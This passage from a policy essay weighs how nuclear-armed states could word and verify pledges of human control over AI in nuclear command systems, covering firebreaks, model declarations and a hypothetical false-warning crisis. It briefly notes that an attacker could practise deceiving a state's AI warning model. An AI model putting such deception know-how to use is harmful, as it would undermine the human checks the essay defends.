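| Physical separation | The links from warning and targeting software to launch systems | Part of the network's layout |

Publishing doctrine is the easiest of these, and UN resolution 80/23 already calls for it. A rival learns very little from a single sentence about human control, but older documents that Strategic Command has released give much more detail, including that lawyers must review preplanned targets and that a warning operator had to act twice. A government could deliberately publish rules at that level of detail and keep them up to date.

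A law is harder to change unnoticed than published doctrine, because a legislature has to vote. It can also give officers a reason to refuse an order. Section 1638 only states a policy, but a law could make it a crime to connect a system that launches without human action, and an engineer ordered to do so would then have grounds to report it. A law would reassure other governments mainly where courts and legislators can defy the leader, and elsewhere it adds little to published doctrine.

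Describing what the humans do is the most useful step a state can take for the effort and risk involved. An observer could see "two officers turn keys together", whereas other governments can argue for years about what "human control" means. Such a description need not endanger the system. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force already tells visitors how Minuteman II crews verified a message and opened the safe, without revealing any codes.

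Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems and on what they have done to reduce the risks. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* added independent audits to this proposal in September 2026. Foreign auditors would face all the obstacles that Lin describes. Domestic auditors with security clearances could examine the code, but other governments would have to trust their findings. Other governments would also have to trust the findings of national fail-safe reviews, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends for every nuclear-armed state.

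A report would be more informative if it answered the same questions for every tool. Lin proposes six signs that a use of AI is less risky:

- Mistakes would have small consequences.
- Businesses are pursuing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can compare it with a known truth.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- A separate safeguard could limit the damage from a failure.

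On the third question, for example, Lin considers AI less risky for preplanned targeting, where people have time to check, than for real-time targeting. A state could answer all six questions without naming any targets.

Reports could also refer to public tests. Perry World House points out that much of this technology comes from private companies, so the standards for testing it are partly public and easier to cite in an agreement than a classified programme. The Federation's memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on both the system and its users. A state could publish the test but keep the score secret, since an enemy might learn from it how often officers accept a false alarm.

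Exercises would let observers see the rule in use. A host could feed an invented attack into a training copy of its warning system and show officers rejecting it. A drill in which nobody answers would reveal more, because observers could see whether the system stops or carries on. However, the host would choose the scenario, and its officers would know they were being watched. The rules used in a crisis may also differ from those shown in the drill. If the drill ran at its real speed, a rival could learn how long a conference takes and plan an attack that finishes sooner, so a sensible host would alter the timings.

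### The transparency paradox

All these measures carry a similar risk, because a more exact description of the human check can better reassure other states but also helps an attacker identify which person or connection to disable. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Perry World House cites, identified this trade-off in arms control generally, where monitoring close enough to catch cheating may reveal enough to endanger the side that allows it.

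"AI-induced transparency paradox" is a fitting name for the nuclear AI version of this trade-off. The term comes from the title of José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender's December 2025 article in Arms Control Today, *Solving the AI-Induced Transparency Paradox in Nuclear Command and Control*, to which Kimball refers readers for further discussion of firebreaks. AI makes the trade-off sharper because an attacker who knew which model a state used might obtain a similar one and practise deceiving it.

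Some facts about a command system are safer to disclose than others. A state loses little by announcing that two officers must confirm an attack if officers at several command posts can do it. If confirmation depends on one officer in one building, disclosing this shows an enemy where to strike. A state with backups can therefore be more open than a state without them, and a government may stay silent to protect a fragile command system as easily as to hide automation.

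States can also disclose how they have connected their systems without disclosing what the software does, and the firebreak proposals start from this possibility.

### Firebreaks

A firebreak is a technical or procedural barrier that stops an AI output from leading to nuclear use without human approval. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argued that the main international efforts on military AI did not adequately address how AI decision support could cause nuclear escalation. Kimball has since given two examples of firebreaks: keeping AI that assists early warning and launch systems physically disconnected from launch authority, and his proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

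In one arrangement, warning software shows its result on a screen. An officer reads it, judges it and passes it on through a separate system that has no cable or radio link to the warning software. A false warning from the software can then reach the people who order and carry out a launch only if a person repeats it. An inspector could check much of this by tracing cables, without reading any code.

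Lin's objection remains, because the host could hide a link or reconnect the systems after the inspectors had left. But doing so would require equipment and people as well as a few altered lines of code, so more could go wrong for a state that cheated. The barrier should also be as simple as possible, such as a missing cable. Kimball calls for "automated" firebreaks, but if these were complex programs, they would be harder to understand, and other states would have to take them on trust as well.

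The Pentagon's plan to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems could make this separation harder to keep. Kimball warns that an error in configuring software meant for conventional forces could then lead to accidental nuclear use. More connections between the two systems would also mean more cables to trace.

Even with perfect physical separation, the officer could still believe a false warning. In his September 2026 *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan said that the most consequential risks may come less from giving AI authority over weapons than from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true". Physical separation therefore protects launch authorization much better than it protects warning assessment. Kimball's second firebreak, the ban on AI in targeting, addresses the information that reaches a leader, but it governs how planners work, so there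 is no physical connection to inspect.

The European Leadership Network, the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab are developing a fuller menu of specific policies, according to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*. They plan to assess these policies for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. They will then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there. The experts' answers could change the menu considerably because, as Shanahan notes, no other nuclear state organizes its decisions exactly as the United States does.

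The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Doing so depends largely on how the agreements are worded.

### One promise, drafted twice

In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the US Air Force promises that "there will always be a human making the decision" to use a nuclear weapon, and that this human will be the President. This promise is better than most official wording because it names an office, but it does not mention what the President must know or what happens if the President does not answer.

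Warning assessment is a harder test, because most declarations cover it only through general words such as "informing". A weak promise might read:

*Humans will remain in the loop when the state assesses warnings of nuclear attack.*

Lin describes an arrangement that would satisfy a requirement for a human in the loop. A fully automated chain processes the satellite and radar data and gives a high-confidence recommendation to the leader, who knows only what the AI has supplied.

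A stronger promise would be:

*At all times, before anyone reports a nuclear attack to the head of state as real, the commander of the warning centre, or the senior officer on duty if the commander does not answer, must confirm it by voice after examining data from at least one sensor that no machine-learning system has processed; if neither answers, the report stays unconfirmed, and no machine may order a launch or a dispersal because of it.*

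It is an ugly sentence, but each part of it closes a gap:

| Clause | Reading it rules out |
|---|---|
| "At all times" | The rule lapses in a crisis or a war |
| "before anyone reports a nuclear attack to the head of state as real" | The officer confirms the attack after the leader has already heard that it is real |
| "the commander of the warning centre, or the senior officer on duty" | Any technician near a screen counts as the human |
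| "must confirm it by voice" | The report goes ahead because nobody objected |
| "after examining data from at least one sensor that no machine-learning system has processed" | The officer merely repeats the AI's verdict |
| "if neither answers, the report stays unconfirmed" | Silence counts as agreement |
| "no machine may order a launch or a dispersal because of it" | Software treats an unconfirmed alarm as sufficient reason to act |

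If the rule treated silence from the warning centre as a sign that there was no attack, an enemy could blind the state by destroying the centre. Under this wording, machines cannot act on an unanswered alarm, but the head of state can still learn of the alarm, and that nobody at the centre has answered, and make a decision.

The longer sentence also avoids some of the terms that have held up diplomacy. Su and colleagues found limited clarity about what states mean by "human control" and "human-in-the-loop", and Russia has objected to making declarations without shared definitions. Governments can agree on whether an officer has spoken without agreeing on what "meaningful" means. They could still dispute whether a two-second glance counts as "examining", or whether a particular filter counts as machine learning. A minimum list of checks would deal with the first problem, and a technical annex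 could deal with the second.

Publishing the sentence also creates a risk, because attackers would learn that one officer's voice matters, and AI can now imitate voices. The state would need to authenticate the speaker, and it could announce that it does so without revealing how.

Observers at a drill could check several of the clauses. They could hear the officer confirm or reject the attack, and ask for a run in which nobody answers. The clause about sensor data would be the hardest to check, because a screen labelled "unprocessed" might still show processed data. The host could put the raw feed beside the AI's display and plant an error in the AI's version. If the officer noticed the difference and rejected the attack, observers would have some evidence that the raw feed was independent of the AI's version and that the officer knew how to use it.

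## Is a launch-only pledge better than a longer list of functions?

A government could make a promise for each of the six functions, as exact as the one about warning assessment. Or it could cover only the decision to launch, which is all that the United States and China have agreed on. The longer pledge would restrict the use of machines more, but rivals might refuse it and the government might fail to keep it.

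### Five model declarations

Real declarations mix their terms, so the comparison below uses five simplified ones:

- Decision only: a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons, as in the Biden-Xi affirmation.
- Decision and execution: humans also issue the order and carry it out. Shanahan sees a growing consensus that AI must not replace human judgement in either.
- Informing and executing: humans keep "control and involvement" in the critical actions on both sides of the decision, as in the British, French and American paper of 2022.
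- Functional list: the text names all six functions, and no machine may complete any of them without a human decision.
- AI-free NC3: the functional list applies, and machine learning may not even advise anyone inside the nuclear command system.

The table shows what each pledge would still allow. For "informing and executing", it uses the weakest reading a government could defend, which requires only that a person be involved.

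| Function | Decision only | Decision and execution | Informing and executing | Functional list | AI-free NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning assessment | A machine may declare an attack | A machine may declare an attack | AI may reach the verdict with a human involved | AI may advise; a human confirms the attack | Fixed-rule filters and displays |
| Attack characterization | A machine may name the attacker and the scale | A machine may name the attacker and the scale | AI may write the summary with a human involved | AI may count and track; a human confirms attacker and scale | Fixed-rule trajectory calculations |
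| Target selection | A machine may write the target list | A machine may write the target list | AI may write peacetime plans, and crisis options with a human involved | AI may propose; a human approves each target | Fixed-rule damage calculations |
| Retargeting | A machine may change targets, even after the decision | A machine may change targets until the order goes out | AI may choose new targets with a human involved | AI may propose; a human approves each assignment | Fixed-rule targeting software |
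| Force dispersal | A machine may order it | A machine may order it | A machine may order it | AI may pick routes; a human orders the move | Fixed-rule readiness tracking |
| Launch authorization | Software may encode, send and carry out the order | Software may encrypt and carry the order, and block invalid ones | Software may do most of the work with a human involved | Software may encrypt and carry the order, and block invalid ones | Fixed-rule encryption and transmission |

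The AI-free model needs its requirement for human decisions because a ban on AI alone would allow a machine with fixed rules to start a nuclear war. Perimeter, as Blair described it, contained no machine learning. The ban also covers only the command system, so an intelligence agency could use AI to find a missile launcher and pass the coordinates to planners who don't use AI.

A text can also have a broad scope but weak requirements. The UN General Assembly asked for "human control and oversight" of entire command systems, which is broader than the functional list. But a government could argue that one officer supervising an automatic process provides oversight, an arrangement the functional list would rule out.

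### One crisis under all five

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in the second week of a conventional war. A machine-learning model that merges satellite and radar data reports 12 incoming missiles, with 96% confidence. The system automatically sends the report to the President's emergency conference. A duty officer is watching and could cancel the report, but does not.

A second model has already adapted a prepared strike option by adding three targets, all mobile launchers that it found that evening. No planner or lawyer has examined these targets. The President sees the warning and three options, asks two questions, and approves the adapted option four minutes after the call begins. Staff at the command centre issue the order, and the missile crews turn their keys.

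| Declaration | Kept or broken? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | Kept | The President decided |
| Decision and execution | Kept | People also issued the order and carried it out |
| Informing and executing | Disputed | The state could count the watching officer and the President's approval as involvement |
| Functional list | Broken twice | Nobody confirmed the attack, and nobody approved the three new targets |
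| AI-free NC3 | Broken before the crisis | The state broke it by installing the models |

These verdicts are the same whether or not the 12 missiles exist. If the missiles were an error in the first model, the state would have started a nuclear war by mistake without breaking its launch-only pledge. If software had also sent the state's own mobile missiles out of their garrisons when the report arrived, only the functional list and the AI-free rule would have forbidden that.

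The functional list is less effective if the story changes in two small ways. Suppose the system waits for the duty officer to press "confirm", which the officer does after reading the model's own summary, and a planner approves each new launcher after looking for 20 seconds at the picture the model supplied. The state has kept to its list, but the President still receives the same warning and the same menu. Naming a function therefore achieves little unless the text also requires the human to look at something the AI did not produce. The officer would then have to check the radar display first, and would not confirm the report if the display was empty.

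The fact that the President had only four minutes matters less than it seems to. On the timeline for missiles from Russia, at most eight were available, and the President would have spent the other four asking about material that the two models had prepared. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary on an appeal by Nobel laureates, proposes as minimum conditions that decision-makers know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The President in the example had the authority and a little time, but nobody had to disclose that a model wrote the option, and nobody on the call could explain the 96%. None of the five declarations requires anyone to tell the leader which parts came from AI, though a state could add that duty to any of them with almost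 no extra burden.

### How Washington and Beijing arrived at one sentence

In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview, two former American officials describe the origins of the short pledge. Pranay Vaddi was the senior director for arms control on President Biden's National Security Council. Chris McGuire worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and later on technology at the White House.

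McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decision-making. Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that. He thinks the sentence got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". Vaddi says the United States then worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China, and that the result was "much simpler, less expansive" than the American text. He considers getting the same sentence into both sides' accounts of a meeting a win in US-China arms control, but he "wouldn't call it an agreement".

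This is the best available evidence that rivals will accept a narrow pledge when they might not accept a broad one. McGuire adds that Chinese officials rarely say anything about nuclear policy. But neither man says whether the Americans proposed the longer wording and were refused, or settled for the shorter sentence from the start, so the account does not show that a longer text would have failed.

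Chinese specialists seem to favour building on the existing sentence. An analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, recommends deepening principles that both sides already share, because nuclear capabilities are too sensitive for much openness in the near term. Perry World House is more hopeful, arguing that AI in nuclear forces may offer more room for cooperation than other nuclear or AI questions. It has started a project to find measures that Beijing might accept.

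### Is the short pledge clear and cheap?

McGuire argues for the narrow pledge mainly because he sees no other function that clearly belongs on the list. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and doing so again could have unpredictable consequences, so he thinks a human must make that decision. He and his colleagues looked for other functions to reserve for humans but found no obvious place to draw a line, because automation keeps spreading and the Pentagon is reluctant to rule out the advantages of automation.

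McGuire, however, is referring to the first decision to use nuclear weapons. Once nuclear weapons are flying, he says, "all bets are off", and AI may be making many decisions, perhaps including some to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi imagines a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region attack their targets without further approval. He stresses that no American nuclear weapon works this way today. A pledge of human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" is clear about the first launch but not about later ones. McGuire would probably accept a strike like the one Vaddi describes as compliant if it came after the first use, but an official in Beijing might not.

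McGuire himself is open to also banning fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems. One possible example is Russia's Poseidon, an unmanned underwater vehicle that has long worried the United States. He reasons that such weapons would add little to existing missiles, while banning them would set a useful norm. The pledge would then cover carrying out a launch decision as well as making it.

The argument that a state gives up little by making the pledge is convincing for the United States. McGuire expects a president to have a very stressful few minutes, but American planners have prepared for the loss of the leadership and are confident that crews will obey a valid order. He believes Russia built its Dead Hand because it trusted its people less, and that for Moscow an automated system "might actually be preferable". He is describing Russian motives as an outsider, and the Soviet designers gave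 a different account. If he is right, though, Russia, which came closest to automating a launch, would give up the most by making the pledge, and the states that were least likely to automate one would give up the least.

### Has it been a first step?

Supporters of the short pledge also expect it to lead to something more detailed. In May 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the Trump administration to reaffirm human control and then have experts from both governments work out what that control means in practice.

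President Trump and President Xi met in Washington that September, 22 months after the original affirmation. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. In the passages it quotes, only the Chinese account includes the affirmation that "AI must be kept under human control", which does not mention nuclear weapons. The American account announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with its next exchange due by November 2026, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. By Vaddi's standard of the same sentence appearing in both accounts, this was a smaller success than the 2024 affirmation.

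The incident channel is a practical step that the 2024 sentence lacked, but it doesn't define anyone's role in a nuclear command system. Lonergan notes that the new arrangements include no enforcement or verification, and prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other. The 2024 pledge has led to more talks but, so far, no agreed human role in any function before the launch decision.

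### The likelier paths to error

A launch-only pledge forbids something that hardly any government wants to do. Vaddi points out that the United States could have let a computer run its war plan long ago, without AI. It kept the decision with the President because using nuclear weapons is a political act. Saltini and Pan conclude that ruling out a machine that seizes control of the missiles does little to address the real risks of an unintended launch.

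Suppose, for illustration, that a machine would launch nuclear weapons on its own once in a million years, and that a leader would launch them because of a false AI warning once in 100,000 years. A launch-only pledge that worked perfectly would remove only the first risk, leaving about 91% of the total. If the state was never going to automate the launch decision, the pledge would reduce the risk even less.

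Shanahan worries that AI may shape what commanders believe, and the crisis above shows how that could happen without breaking the pledge. The Arms Control Association describes how a conventional war could escalate. A planning program proposes strikes to weaken an enemy's conventional forces, but poor code or faulty data causes it to underestimate the danger of escalation. One proposed target is a command post that also serves the enemy's nuclear missiles. The enemy could take its destruction for the start of an attack on those missiles. If both the program and the attacking weapons are partly autonomous, each group of supervisors might assume that the other had checked for this risk.

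None of the five declarations would prevent that strike, because they all concern a state's use of its own nuclear weapons and this state has used only conventional ones.

Little in the public record since 2024 supports Saltini and Pan's warning that a launch-only pledge could create a false sense of security. Congress and the General Assembly have both gone further than the Biden-Xi affirmation, and researchers have kept proposing stronger rules. The warning may still be right about defence ministries, where complacency would matter most and be harder for outsiders to see. The pledge is also still useful in the rare case where the leader is dead or out of contact.

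### What a broader text would give up

The main reason to want a broader declaration is that it also covers the warning leaders receive and the options they are given. Critics object that broader declarations would ban useful tools, that states would break them immediately, or that they would be too vague to bind anyone. The strength of each objection depends on how the declaration is worded.

The complaint about useful tools applies to the AI-free model. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to greatly benefit early warning. Vaddi suggests that faster analysis could give a president more time to decide, and that software could track which targets other weapons had already destroyed during a nuclear war. Vaddi also suggests that AI might reduce the number of nuclear weapons a state needs. Planners who are unsure where a mobile launcher is may assign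 two or three warheads to it, but a conventional weapon that waits nearby and finds the launcher quickly could be used instead.

That last example is cause for concern as well as hope, because a conventional weapon that can reliably destroy mobile nuclear launchers also gives the launchers' owner a reason to use them early. Vaddi and McGuire are persuasive about early warning, where the benefit doesn't depend on threatening anyone's ability to retaliate.

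An AI-free declaration would also be false from the start for some states. India suggested that AI could improve nuclear command systems, and the head of US Strategic Command has testified that AI is integral to the command's mission. The votes and statements of the nuclear-armed states therefore don't support what Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, told the South China Morning Post. He said countries broadly agree that nuclear command and control should stay "strictly outside the ambit of AI". A government that signed such a declaration would have to remove tools it already uses, or define "AI" or "nuclear command" narrowly enough to exclude them. Changing the definitions is easier and would lead other states to expect evasion.

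A list of functions avoids both problems because it lets AI advise on every function. A state could still break its pledge if its software already completes a listed function alone, but it can check for this before publishing by reviewing its procedures one function at a time.

The formula about "informing and executing" and the General Assembly's resolution are weak mainly because they are vague. The functional list is more exact, but governments may treat whatever it omits as permitted, a problem that general wording avoids. The six functions leave out the cancellation of a valid order, for example, and new technology will create acts that nobody thought to name. Adding a sentence that says the list does not authorize automation elsewhere would help, but it would bring back some of the vagueness.

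A longer list also takes more people to negotiate. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that China handles AI and nuclear weapons in the same department of its foreign ministry. In Washington, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share the work. Each new item gives another office a reason to object, and McGuire's experience suggests that the Pentagon would object to many. Pentagon officials let the first sentence through partly because they had more pressing concerns, and they are unlikely to be so inattentive again.

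### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026 an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders tried to combine a narrow rule with a broad one in *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), usually called the Rome Declaration. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report in *AI for peace* that more than a dozen laureates signed it in Rome on 16 July.

Its narrow rule is that an automated system should never make "the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon". The word "final" makes this rule at least as narrow as the Biden-Xi sentence, since the President in the four-minute crisis made the final decision. But "never" allows no exception for a war that has already begun, so the rule excludes the automated campaign that McGuire half expects.

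The broad rule would be a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It could cover all six functions and still let states keep tools that improve early warning, because using those carefully is not reckless. But the whole dispute between McGuire and Kimball is about which uses are reckless. The declaration does not settle that, so almost any government could sign such a treaty without changing what it does.

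Two less quotable requests in the declaration have more practical value. The first is for nuclear-armed states to conduct fail-safe reviews, which test whether a person or an AI system could take control of their forces without authority. The second is for them to lengthen decision time and give up launch on warning. The European Leadership Network commentary supports the reviews because states would have to repeat them as the technology changes. It suggests starting with voluntary exchanges on how each state applies human control, because governments probably cannot negotiate a treaty quickly. Its model is the Vienna Document, a European arrangement under which states exchange military information and announce large exercises.

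### The Brookings proposals

Two months later, before the Washington summit, the American scholar Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published more specific rules in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The dialogue's work helps to inform official talks.

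Baptista and Chen summarize proposals by Jiang and Sisson. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure.

The rule about cyberattacks addresses a danger that all five model declarations miss. One side's defensive software could trace an intrusion to a network that carries the other side's missile warnings, and disable that network. The other government would lose part of its warning system during a crisis and might have minutes to decide whether an attack had begun. This could happen without either leader deciding anything about nuclear weapons, and without the first state breaking any promise about its own weapons.

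Such a rule might also be easier to negotiate than a list of internal functions. It concerns what a state does to its rival, so neither side would have to describe how its own officers assess a warning or choose a target. But attribution would be difficult, because a state that suffered an attack could not easily tell whether a person had ordered it. Sisson argues that the victim might also struggle to distinguish a malfunction from a deliberate act.

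To address that problem, Jiang proposes a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The existing crisis line has a discouraging record. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls after a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. A hotline would therefore be too slow for a crisis that lasts minutes, unless both sides agreed in advance that a duty officer could send a short standard message.

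Jiang also wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. A shared definition would make the short pledge much stronger without adding functions to it. For example, a definition that required the leader to receive an independently confirmed warning would extend the launch pledge to warning assessment. Because of that broader scope, the definition would probably be as hard to negotiate as a list. Neither government has publicly endorsed any of these proposals.

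### Ranking uses by risk

Other writers would assess how dangerous each use of AI is instead of looking for functions to forbid. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin sees real benefits in predictive maintenance and planning, if states put avoiding catastrophe first and preserve human judgement in critical decisions. His six signs of a less risky use distinguish fairly well between four possible tools. The answers below are estimates based on the evidence for each function, and Lin might answer some differently.

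| Sign of lower risk | Predicting which parts will fail | Proposing targets in peacetime | Merging sensor data into a warning | Building strike options in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually | No | No | No |
| Businesses pursue something similar | Yes | Partly, in image search | Partly, in combining sensors | Partly, in planning software |
| People have time to review | Yes | Yes | A few minutes | A few minutes |
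| People can compare the output with a known truth | Yes | Often | Not for a nuclear attack | No |
| The system works without the AI | Yes | Yes | Only if officers keep the direct feeds | Yes, with the prepared options |
| A separate safeguard limits the damage | Inspection | Legal review | A second sensor | A limit to approved targets |

A list of functions would treat the second and fourth tools alike, since both propose targets. The ranking shows why a state might allow one freely and restrict the other, and what would make a risky tool safer. For example, warning software is less dangerous if officers keep the direct feeds, which a state can ensure without waiting for a treaty.

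Ranking has its own problems. Someone has to choose the categories, and a broad one can include a dangerous use without naming it, as "force management" includes the order to disperse. A ranking also has to separate fixed-rule programs from machine learning, or one score will cover two different kinds of tool. A government that badly wanted a tool could score it generously, and other governments could not see how it reached the score.

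Saltini and Pan would replace such scores with a measured result, as regulators of nuclear power stations have partly done. Early rules prescribed particular safety equipment, while later ones increasingly set a goal and let the operator decide how to meet it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates the difference with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by rip cord or automatic device. By 1986 the commission had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest a limit of 1 in 10 million a year. If all nine nuclear-armed states met it, the chance of an accidental launch somewhere would be slightly under one in a million a year.

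The weak point of risk-ranking is still the human failure rate, which is hard to measure. Power station regulators also struggled to measure human error and safety culture, so they kept some fixed requirements and several layers of protection. A nuclear-armed state could likewise set numerical limits for sensors and software, and fixed rules for human decisions whose reliability it cannot measure. It could then use risk-ranking to decide which tools to test hardest, but its declaration would still have to name the human acts that are required regardless of any risk score.

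Ranking may be most useful as a subject for diplomacy. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* supports Sisson's proposal that Chinese and American experts build a "hierarchy of risks" together. They could rank hypothetical systems to avoid revealing real ones. If both sides put an AI-built target list near the top, their governments would have some basis for agreeing on a second sentence. If they disagreed, each would learn what the other was unwilling to give up.

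### Two declarations at once

The strongest argument for the short pledge is that rivals will accept it, but this matters only for agreements with them. A state can publish a longer list for its own forces without a rival's consent. It can also make both promises at once, as the United States did in 2024. In October, according to the Arms Control Association, the Biden administration repeated its policy on "informing and executing" in a new framework for AI in national security. In November, Biden agreed to the shorter pledge with Xi, and the broader American policy stayed in force.

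A government that has made both a joint launch-only pledge and a longer national declaration may quote whichever suits it. When a critic asks about AI in its warning centre, it can reply that a human will always make the decision to launch. To prevent this, the national declaration should state that joint texts with other countries add to it and never replace it. A unilateral list also has a drawback, since a state that has already restricted itself has less to offer in later negotiations. But a rule that keeps false warnings from reaching a state's own President is worth having even if no rival adopts it.
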